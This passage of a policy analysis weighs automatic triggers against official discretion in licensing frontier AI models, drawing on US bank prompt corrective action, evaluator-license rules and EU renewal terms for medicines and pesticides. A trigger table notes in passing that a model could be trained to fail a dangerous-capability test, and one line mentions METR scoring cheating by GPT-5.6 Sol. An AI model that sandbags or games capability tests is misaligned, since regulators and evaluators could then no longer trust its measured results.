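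The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, which the treaty's wording did not cover. A 1979 agreement explicitly banned such missiles.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed more completely. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and wrote detailed rules for them, but excluded recordings stored on computer drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the Ninth Circuit held that the act did not apply. The court recognized that any manufacturer could escape the law by passing music through a computer first. An AI trigger tied to the score of "the model" could fail in the same way if developers moved the dangerous ability into a separate tool.

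The article accepts that an imperfect proxy can still be worth using. Some people drive safely at 60 miles per hour and others dangerously at 50, but a speed limit is much easier to enforce than a duty to drive safely. It recommends using fewer proxies, reviewing them often, and stating the purpose in the text. Stating the purpose conflicts somewhat with the aim of an automatic trigger, because officials who can broaden or narrow a trigger by appealing to its purpose regain much of their discretion. The historical cases show how rules fail, but not whether a standard would have done better.

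### Prompt corrective action for banks

American banking law is the closest thing to a real test of automatic triggers. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, GAO's 1991 testimony *Bank Supervision* reported that regulators could and should have acted more strongly against troubled banks in 37 of 72 cases. It called for a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

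Congress passed a version of this idea the same year, though it tied most of the triggers to capital instead of unsafe practices. A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government's deposit insurance fund. The law, U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, sets up a system called prompt corrective action, which sorts banks into five categories and requires regulators to take harsher measures as capital falls.

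The table gives two of the main ratios that applied during the financial crisis that began in 2007, as set out in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The leverage ratio compares capital with total assets, and the risk-based ratio gives more weight to risky assets.

| Category | Leverage ratio | Total risk-based ratio | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | 10% or more | None |
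| Adequately capitalized | 4% or more | 8% or more | Limits on some deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 4% | Under 8% | A plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 3% | Under 6% | At least one measure from a list, such as selling shares or dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Not used | A receiver, generally within 90 days |

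A bank with $1 billion in assets reaches the lowest category when its tangible equity, roughly its capital without items such as goodwill, falls to $20 million. A 2 percent fall in the value of its assets would then eliminate that equity. Within 90 days, its regulator must appoint a receiver to take over the bank or choose an alternative. To choose an alternative, the regulator must document why it would work better and get the agreement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund. The alternative expires after another 90 days unless the regulator justifies it again.

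A final deadline makes repeated extensions difficult. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it first became so, the regulator must appoint a receiver. A bank is exempt only if it meets four conditions, including positive net worth and a falling share of bad loans, and both the regulator's head and the FDIC's chair certify that it is viable.

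Regulators also have discretion to be stricter than the ratios require. After notice and a chance for a hearing, they can treat a bank in an unsafe condition much as if it were one category lower, but they can't use this power to put a bank in the lowest category.

### What happened in the financial crisis

From 2006 through September 2010, GAO found, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories.

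| Outcome by September 2010 | Banks |
|---|---|
| Failed | 270 |
| Still undercapitalized or on the FDIC's list of problem banks | 223 |
| Dissolved with little or no loss to the insurance fund | 46 |
| Open and off both lists | 30 |

All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without triggering the system. After controlling for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the estimate was not statistically significant.

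This comparison has limits. Every bank was subject to the law, so the 25 banks do not show what would have happened without it. They also tended to be larger, and may have had more capital but less cash on hand. Because the comparison covers only failed banks, it leaves out any bank that avoided failure because of the triggers. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to avoid the triggers, a benefit that would not appear in these figures.

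The evidence that the triggers operated too late is stronger. Of the 270 banks, 108 had already fallen past the first of the three categories when regulators first acted under the system. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalized for two quarters or less. Capital falls only after a bank records its losses, and bad loans were a much earlier warning sign. At the end of 2007, overdue loans and similar problem assets made up 3.2 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 1 percent at healthy banks.

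GAO built a model that combined capital with earnings, bad loans, cash-like assets and unstable funding. Using data from early 2008, the model estimated an average chance of failure within a year of about 20 percent for banks that later failed without triggering the system, compared with 3 percent for healthy banks. Under the error-cost formula, a 20 percent chance justifies intervening if the harm avoided is more than four times the harm from intervening by mistake.

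But regulators with discretion also acted late. They had put 82.5 percent of 252 failed banks on a watch list within the two years before they failed, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. Even so, half of a group of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009 received no enforcement action outside the trigger system until the last 180 days before failure. That share fell to about 22 percent for later failures. GAO noted that these delays resembled those it found in 1991, before the law existed.

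The triggers therefore took effect promptly but relied on late information, and officials were slow to use the earlier information they had. The law does seem to have helped at the end of the process. Regulators told GAO that the 90-day deadline helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to spare them, and that advance notice brought higher bids from buyers. These are the regulators' own accounts, and GAO did not quantify the time saved.

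Later work mostly agrees about the weakness. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that regulators had applied the triggers properly, but that the triggers' reliance on capital and the speed of the downturn had limited their effect (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011). *Fixing prompt corrective action* (Kupiec, 2016) recommends a ratio based on bad assets as an early warning. The problem remains, since Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalized shortly before it failed in a run in March 2023.

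GAO also surveyed 29 experts from research, industry and the regulators, and 23 wanted to change the system. Their preferred options included higher capital ratios and an extra trigger based on something other than capital. One expert warned that higher ratios would lead regulators to intervene in more banks that are healthy. In the formula, this is the harm from a mistaken suspension.

### Findings that end an evaluator's license

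The FRONTIER Act contains a mandatory trigger, but it applies to the outside evaluators that assess the largest developers. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives directs the Commerce Department to write regulations under which six findings require it to revoke an evaluator's license. A California law signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has a similar list. It requires a state agency to write procedures by 2028 for suspending or ending an evaluator's official designation, including ways to consider six matters.

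| Ground | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading information | Revoke, if the evaluator's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | Consider material misrepresentations |
| Departure from a plan or standards | Revoke, if it materially impairs the work | Consider |
| Lost independence | Revoke | Consider conflicts of interest that impair it |
| Verified models turn out to be inadequately safe | Revoke, unless the evaluator gave warning | Not listed |
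| Methods made obsolete by technology | Revoke | Not listed |
| Other failures | Revoke for any breach of the evaluator's duties | Consider poor records, security lapses and conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence |

The federal bill's list requires revocation once an official makes a finding, but it leaves the official discretion over whether to make one. An official can read a capital ratio off a bank's accounts, but deciding whether a method is "obsolete" takes judgment. The list also sets no deadline for a finding, so an official who wants to keep an evaluator in business can avoid revocation by not making one.

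Revoking an evaluator's license is a poor remedy for obsolete methods. If new scaffolding made every evaluator's hacking test obsolete in the same month, the Commerce Department would have to revoke all their licenses, and nobody could assess the developers. The bill already requires evaluators to plan for keeping their methods current, so it would be better for obsolescence to trigger a deadline for updating them, with revocation only if the evaluator missed the deadline.

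The fourth ground works as a presumption that the evaluator can rebut. If a model it verified proves inadequately safe, the evaluator must show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer's failure to make it was to blame. An evaluator that tested competently but missed a danger no one could have found would still lose its license. Evaluators could protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, which would bury the important ones.

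California lets its agency weigh these things case by case. That choice is easier to defend there because the law doesn't require any developer to hire an evaluator. The agency must also review its criteria regularly, and it could probably treat obsolete methods as a failure to follow appropriate standards.

The error-cost formula partly supports stricter triggers for evaluators than for models. Mistakenly removing one of a dozen available evaluators does little harm, so the regulator should act on weak evidence. The harm would be much greater if only two were available.

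### Candidate triggers for models

A good trigger should be easy to establish, hard to manipulate and early enough to prevent harm. The bank ratios were easy to establish but tended to trigger too late. The table compares four facts that an AI license might use as triggers.

| Trigger | Establishing it | Gaming it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score above a limit | Easy if the license fixes the method | Train the model to fail the test, or test it weakly | Can precede harm, if someone runs a good test |
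| Stolen weights | Hard, because thieves copy files quietly | Keep few logs, or call the theft unproven | The danger already exists when anyone finds out |
| Proven false statement | Slow, because it takes evidence and a hearing | Write vaguely | Often months or years |
| Required test or report not delivered | Very easy | Deliver something empty | None |

A benchmark score is the closest equivalent to a capital ratio, and it measures a danger before it causes damage. But scores depend heavily on the test method, so only a confirmed result should lead to an automatic suspension.

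The theft of a model's weights is a good trigger for measures such as warning the government and isolating the remaining copies within hours, but a poor one for suspending sales, which would not stop the thieves.

Proof that a developer made a false statement usually comes too late to prevent the first harm. How much doubt the false statement casts on the developer's other evidence varies, so it is a better trigger for mandatory review than for mandatory suspension.

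Of the four, the undelivered test is probably the best suited to automatic action. Under banking law, an undercapitalized bank that fails to submit an acceptable plan on time faces the measures meant for significantly undercapitalized banks, even if its capital has not fallen further. An AI license could likewise suspend a developer's permission to sell a model when a required test is two weeks overdue, until the developer delivers it. The developer would control whether this happens, though the regulator would still have to reject on-time submissions that contained nothing useful.

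### The case for triggers and the case for discretion

The watch-list figures are the best argument for automatic triggers. Officials had identified most of the failing banks more than a year in advance, yet many still waited to act. An AI regulator would face companies with more money and political influence than most of those banks, and if it hesitated, a model's entire commercial life could pass before it acted. A trigger also protects developers, because a government can't apply it only to a company it dislikes. Investors and customers can see in advance which result would halt a model and prepare for it.

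Regulators may still apply automatic triggers less strictly to the largest companies. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that big banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Nearly every frontier developer would be in a position similar to that of the big banks.

The strongest argument for discretion is that the capital ratios Congress chose as triggers were slow to reflect danger, even though bankers had been measuring capital for generations. Nobody has that much experience with AI benchmarks. Officials can also consider facts that a score omits, such as whether safeguards are working, and respond to dangers that the drafters did not foresee.

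Automatic triggers can also affect many firms at once. An industry group complained to GAO that prompt corrective action worsens downturns by restricting many banks at the same time. In AI, a single new piece of scaffolding could push every licensed model over its limit on the same day. If all the suspensions were automatic, a hospital could not switch to a rival model, and each mistaken suspension would do far more harm than it would alone. Officials with discretion could keep one model running under tight conditions while they dealt with the others.

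### Designs in between

A statute can combine the two approaches by making one step automatic and leaving another to judgment.

| Design | What is automatic | What officials decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic review | The regulator must open a review and finish it by a deadline | Whether to impose a measure, and which | Officials can review promptly and do nothing |
| Rebuttable presumption | A stated measure takes effect unless the developer disproves the danger | Whether the rebuttal succeeds | A safe model may stay restricted because proof is hard |
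| Duty to explain inaction | The regulator must publish its reasons if it does not act | Everything else | Officials can reuse standard phrases |

In the earlier example, the regulator's laboratory confirmed that a model broke into 31 percent of test networks, above the limit of 25 percent. Under an automatic review, the regulator might have five days to open the case and 30 days to decide it. This design protects best against false alarms, but it would have done little for the banks on the watch list, because their regulators already knew about their problems.

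Under a presumption, the developer would have to restrict the model to vetted customers after ten days unless it proved that its safeguards controlled the danger. If the standard of proof only required the developer to show that the model was more likely safe than not, it could keep selling a model with a 40 percent chance of being dangerous. If restricting a dangerous model would prevent $1 billion of harm and restricting a safe one would cost $50 million, the developer should have to show that the probability of danger is below 4.8 percent. A lower standard would make sense for a restriction that was very expensive or prevented little harm.

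The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce ignore even strong evidence of danger. A duty to explain inaction would fill this gap, and requiring a second agency to agree would make it harder to give an empty explanation. The rules for critically undercapitalized banks show how to combine automatic triggers with discretion. They set a default measure but allow a documented alternative, which needs the FDIC's agreement and has an expiry date.

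An AI version would need shorter deadlines because developers replace their models so quickly. An exemption might last 14 days and be renewable only once without new test results. The regulator should also be able to impose the restriction before the ten days end if waiting would be dangerous, as bank regulators can act before a ratio requires them to.

Congress also added a check on regulators who act too late. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, an inspector general ordinarily must report on why the bank failed and how the regulator supervised it, and the agency must release the report on request. An AI statute could require a similar report after any serious incident involving a model that had crossed a trigger. The report would cover any period when the regulator knew the model had crossed the trigger but left it on sale.

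## Fixed-term or open-ended licenses: a comparison of licensing systems

A fixed-term license ends on a known date unless the developer persuades the regulator to renew it, whereas most grounds for suspension or revocation depend on someone noticing a problem. Regulators of reactors, medicines and pesticides have chosen very different license lengths. The European Union has just dropped the standard fixed term for medicines and is debating whether to do the same for pesticides.

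### What an end date changes

An end date shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, which matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a license requires that a model break into no more than 25 percent of test networks, and after a year one laboratory measures 21 percent and another measures 29 percent. The regulator would struggle to prove that the model had exceeded the limit if the license were open-ended, but if it were about to expire, the developer would struggle to prove that the model had stayed within the limit.

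Opponents of the EU's pesticide reform similarly argue that, without periodic reviews, a product would stay on the market by default and officials would have to start a procedure to restrict it (UA.News, *EU may abolish regular pesticide reviews*, relaying a France 24 report).

### Reactors in the United States and Britain

An American reactor license lasts up to 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can renew it for up to 20 years at a time. A British nuclear site license has no end date, but its conditions require the operator to review the plant's safety periodically, usually every ten years, and the regulator can stop the plant if it finds the result unsatisfactory.

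Over 40 years, a British operator would carry out about four of these reviews, while an American operator might apply for its first renewal near the end. The British regulator therefore gets a new safety argument more often, even though its licenses never expire. This comparison slightly understates the NRC's oversight, since the NRC also inspects plants continually and can order backfits during the term. Still, the British system shows that legislators can require regular reviews without setting an end date.

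In the United States, the NRC's renewal review is also narrower than its original safety review and concentrates on how the owner will manage aging equipment. The NRC has granted nearly every renewal it has decided, but this is weak evidence about how strict the regulator is. Owners who expect to fail can close a plant instead of applying, and others make repairs before they apply.

### Medicines in the European Union

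Under the EU's current rule, a new medicine's authorization lasts five years. The company then applies for one renewal, after which the authorization usually has no end date. A review at five years is useful because a medicine's first years on the market can reveal side effects too rare to appear in trials.

Under the new law, as the European Medicines Agency (EMA) describes it, an authorization will by default be valid indefinitely, without even that first renewal. Labmate Online's *EMA welcomes agreement to revise pharmaceutical law in European Union* reports the agency's view that routine renewals create work without a proportionate benefit to public health. The agency's scientific committees will still be able to require a renewal if safety concerns justify one.

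The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted the reform on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma* (2026), and Parliament gave final approval in November. RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026) reports that the EU published the reform on 3 December and that it enters into force on 23 December. The new rules apply from 2028, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*.

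Medicines regulators can drop routine renewals partly because doctors and companies already report side effects to them. An AI regulator would need working systems for incident reporting and misuse monitoring before it could drop renewals for the same reason.

### Pesticides in the European Union

The EU approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that acts on pests or weeds, for ten years at first and 15 on renewal, as De La Feld explained in *European Commission opens the door to greater pesticide use in agriculture* (2025). The manufacturer has to apply for renewal at least three years before the approval ends.

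The insecticide chlorpyrifos is a well-known example of a danger found on review. The EU authorized it in 2006. In 2019 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it could not set a safe level of exposure, and in early 2020 member states got three months to withdraw every product containing it. The review worked, but it was slow, since the original ten-year approval should have ended in 2016.

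Delays of this kind are common. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counted 210 substances with renewals under way in December 2025. In *Omnibus X* (2026), an email to the French legislator Benoît Biteau, EFSA's director, Kriz, estimated that clearing about 200 pending applications would take eight years with existing resources, or three years with 50 more staff and €15 million. Biteau had complained that a committee of member states systematically extends approvals that would otherwise expire during a review, even though EU courts have held that such extensions must be exceptional.

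In December 2025 the Commission proposed to end fixed terms for approvals of most active substances. Approvals for more hazardous substances, and for the finished products that farmers buy, would still expire. The Commission would select other substances for a full renewal or a targeted reassessment. Its staff argue that the fixed cycle uses up reviewers' time without a matching gain in safety, and that dropping it would save about €49.6 million a year. It is unclear how many substances would benefit. The staff document refers to "most", but an EU official told reporters "it is not true that the majority will be renewed indefinitely", according to De La Feld.

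Kriz's figures weaken the Commission's case. He attributes the backlog mainly to a lack of resources in the member states, which suggests that the reviews are understaffed rather than pointless. The proposal would also leave the existing queue in place, because the 210 renewals already under way would continue.

The member states want a smaller change. According to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers*, on 30 September the Council backed open-ended approvals only for low-risk pesticide substances, and approvals of 15 years and then 25 years for most others. In the same package, the Council kept end dates for biocides, such as disinfectants, but dropped routine renewal for most feed additives.

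Parliament has not settled its position, so the current terms remain in force. Agri update's *Pesticidy povolené na dobu neurčitou?* (2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree on 23 November and planned to meet again on 14 December, with a committee vote possible in January or February 2027. In Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026), Herbert Dorfmann, who is steering the bill through Parliament, says that "unlimited" does not mean "unconditional", because officials could reopen an approval whenever new evidence revealed a risk. That safeguard depends on someone looking for the evidence. Under a fixed term, the manufacturer must submit a new file, while under the Council's text EFSA would regularly search the scientific literature and monitoring data.

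| License | Term | Later reviews | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor | Up to 40 years | Renewal for up to 20 years at a time | In force |
| British nuclear site | None | Safety review about every ten years | In force |
| EU medicine, old rule | Five years | One renewal, then usually none | Applies until 2028 |
| EU medicine, new rule | None by default | Renewal if safety concerns justify it | Adopted; applies from 2028 |
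| EU pesticide substance | Ten years | Renewal for up to 15 years | In force |
| Commission's pesticide proposal | None for most substances | Full or targeted review of selected substances | Waiting for Parliament |
| Council's pesticide position | None if low-risk; otherwise usually 15 years | Renewal for 25 years | Waiting for Parliament |

### When the regulator misses the date

In the United States, a license for a continuing activity "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency" if the licensee has made a "timely and sufficient application" for renewal. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* sets out this rule in section 558(c) of title 5, which also contains the rule on notice and cure. For many NRC licenses, timely means at least 30 days before expiry, according to the eCFR's *Effect of timely renewal application*, which treats power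 plants separately.

Keeping a license in force while a timely renewal application is pending is fair to the business, but it can turn a fixed term into an open-ended one. Indian Point 2, a reactor north of New York City, reached the end of its 40-year license in September 2013 with a renewal application from 2007 still pending. The reactor kept running under the old license until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the license in 2018.

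The effect would be proportionally larger for AI. If a developer with a one-year license applied for renewal 30 days before it expired and the review took nine months, the license would last about 20 months. For the last eight months, the burden would be back on the regulator, which would need a ground to suspend the license. A developer that doubted its chances would have a reason to prolong the review by filing an enormous application and answering questions slowly.

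The word "sufficient" gives the agency some protection, because it can refuse to treat an incomplete file as an application. Kriz thinks rejecting incomplete files could help prevent backlogs in Europe too. Congress could also write a different rule for AI. Ending the license on its original date even if the regulator had not decided would punish the developer for the regulator's delay and let officials refuse a renewal by doing nothing. A better rule might give the regulator 60 days to decide. If it missed that deadline, the developer could keep serving existing customers but could not add new ones until it had an answer.

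### How far the frontier moves during a term

Time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly the evidence behind an AI license could become outdated. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimates that they doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. The UK AI Security Institute calculated 4.2 months in May 2026, using an 80 percent success rate rather than 50 percent, and Anthropic gave a figure of roughly four months in June.

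If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a term of *t* months.

| Term | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| One year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 64 times |
| Five years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

The last row is a calculation rather than a forecast, but it suggests that copying the five-year term used for medicines would make little sense for AI.

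Even the other rows need caution. METR tests mostly software tasks, considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and got very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it scored cheating. Also, a model that can handle tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous.

The larger limit is that these figures describe the best models available at each date, not the licensed model. A model licensed in January will not be able to handle tasks eight times as long a year later just because newer models can. New scaffolding may make it more capable, but someone has to measure that gain separately.

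Progress elsewhere affects the risk from a licensed model indirectly. Newer models may help attackers write better scaffolding for the licensed model, but they also reduce the danger it adds beyond what other models already pose. The developer's own progress has a more direct effect, since by the end of the term the developer may be training and storing models far more capable than those it had when the regulator examined it.

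### Terms for developers and terms for models

OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT within six months of releasing it. A one-year license for such a model would usually expire after most people had stopped using it.

Renewal would be a slow safeguard. Suppose a danger arises at a random time during a term of *T* months, nobody acts on it before renewal, and the regulator decides *R* months after the original end date. The danger then lasts *T*/2 + *R* months on average. With a one-year term and a three-month delay, the average is nine months, longer than GPT-5.5 stayed in ChatGPT. A six-month term would cut the average to six months but double the number of renewals.

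Fixed terms suit a license for the developer better than a license for each model. The company's security, monitoring and record of honest reporting carry over from one model to the next, so they would still be relevant at a review every two years. The reviews would also be manageable, since five developers with two-year licenses would produce an average of 2.5 renewals a year. If each developer had eight models on sale under one-year licenses, the regulator would face 40 renewals a year, which could create a backlog like the European one.

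Each new model would still need its own approval before release, and that approval could be open-ended. The law could require a new safety submission for any model still on sale after, say, 18 months. It should also require developers to keep protecting the weights after the license ends.

The drawback of a developer license is that everything the company does depends on one decision. Investors in long-lived data centers would worry about a license that ends after two years. The regulator could reassure them by publishing the renewal criteria in advance and by renewing most of a license even when it had doubts about one activity.

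Refusing to renew a large company's license could be as hard as revoking it. Renewal could then involve a lot of paperwork with no real chance of refusal. It would still be useful if the regulator added conditions or dropped outdated ones, so the share of licenses changed at renewal would be a better measure of its usefulness than the share refused.

### Suspensions that expire

The FRONTIER Act puts time limits on suspensions rather than on licenses. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90. The Secretary of Commerce can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only after a new finding based on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal".

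The bill does not limit the number of renewals. To keep a model off the market for a year, the Secretary would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, with four written findings of imminent catastrophic risk.

A developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the Secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional order lapsed. After that, the Secretary could not issue a final order, and could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different. A delay of a few days could put a dangerous model back on sale without anyone having decided that it was safe.

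An expiry date is a good safeguard for an emergency power because it prevents a halt from continuing through neglect. It works less well when the danger lies in the model's weights, which will be the same when a 90-day order expires. Officials would have to prove the same danger four times a year, possibly with fewer staff and less political support each time. A statute could allow 180-day orders after two renewals, or require the developer to show what had changed from then on.

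### Yearly audits in place of renewal

Regular audits can do some of what renewal does without putting the whole license at risk. Illinois's S.B. 315 relies on yearly audits, and the FRONTIER Act would require them for large developers nationally. The Office of Rep. Trahan lists the Illinois law among the state statutes that the original version of the bill was meant to override.

Under the federal bill, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer then publishes the report with sensitive parts removed. This gives the public a dated audit report every year, requires few government staff, and gives investors little reason to fear a sudden loss of permission.

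An audit produces a report but, unlike a renewal, does not require a decision on whether the developer keeps its license. If the auditor finds serious failures, the developer can keep selling the model while the government seeks a fine or an injunction. The audit also would not test whether the evidence for the model's safety is still sound.

A licensing law could make audits a closer substitute for renewal by having the auditor check whether the main claims in the safety submission still held. If the auditor found that a claim no longer held, or if the audit were more than a month late, the developer would have to make a new case for the affected part of its license within 60 days. Developers with clean audits would never have to apply for renewal, which would give them a strong reason to choose a lenient auditor, so the regulator should assign auditors or at least rotate them.

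### Renewal brought forward by events

A licensing system could require renewal at any time, not just on a fixed date. For the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official order an extra assessment at any time to check an evaluator's findings, see whether the developer had made recommended fixes, or respond to a significant change in risk, such as after a critical safety incident. Unlike renewal, however, this assessment would not require the developer to justify staying on the market.

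A license could require that by moving its own end date. Suppose a developer receives a two-year license in January 2027. The license lists the events that bring renewal forward:

- a confirmed test score above the stated limit;
- an incident that contradicts a claim in the safety submission;
- an audit that finds such a claim unsound.

In April, the regulator's laboratory confirms a score of 31 percent, above the limit of 25 percent. The end date for selling that model changes to 90 days after the confirmation. The developer has the first 30 days to file a new submission, and the regulator has the remaining 60 to decide. If the regulator misses its deadline, the developer can sell only to vetted customers until the regulator decides. The rest of the license keeps its original end date.

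Early renewal differs from an automatic review because the developer has to make the new case for safety, so doubtful evidence counts against the developer. It also focuses the regulator's time on models about which something has changed. The Commission makes the same argument for targeted reassessment of pesticides. Under its proposal, the Commission would choose the substances after consulting EFSA, but the EESC, an advisory body representing employers, workers and other groups, wants EFSA to be able to call for a reassessment itself. An AI law could likewise let the regulator's technical staff start an early renewal, so that the decision would not depend on a political appointee's willingness to confront a large company.

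Early renewal again depends on someone noticing the event, so the two-year date should remain as a backstop. A developer would also argue that moving up the end date amounts to revocation and entitles it to notice and a chance to comply. Congress could avoid much of that dispute by writing the early date into the statute as a term of every license. The list of events that trigger early renewal should also be exhaustive, so that officials could not use the threat of it as leverage and investors could rely on the two-year term.
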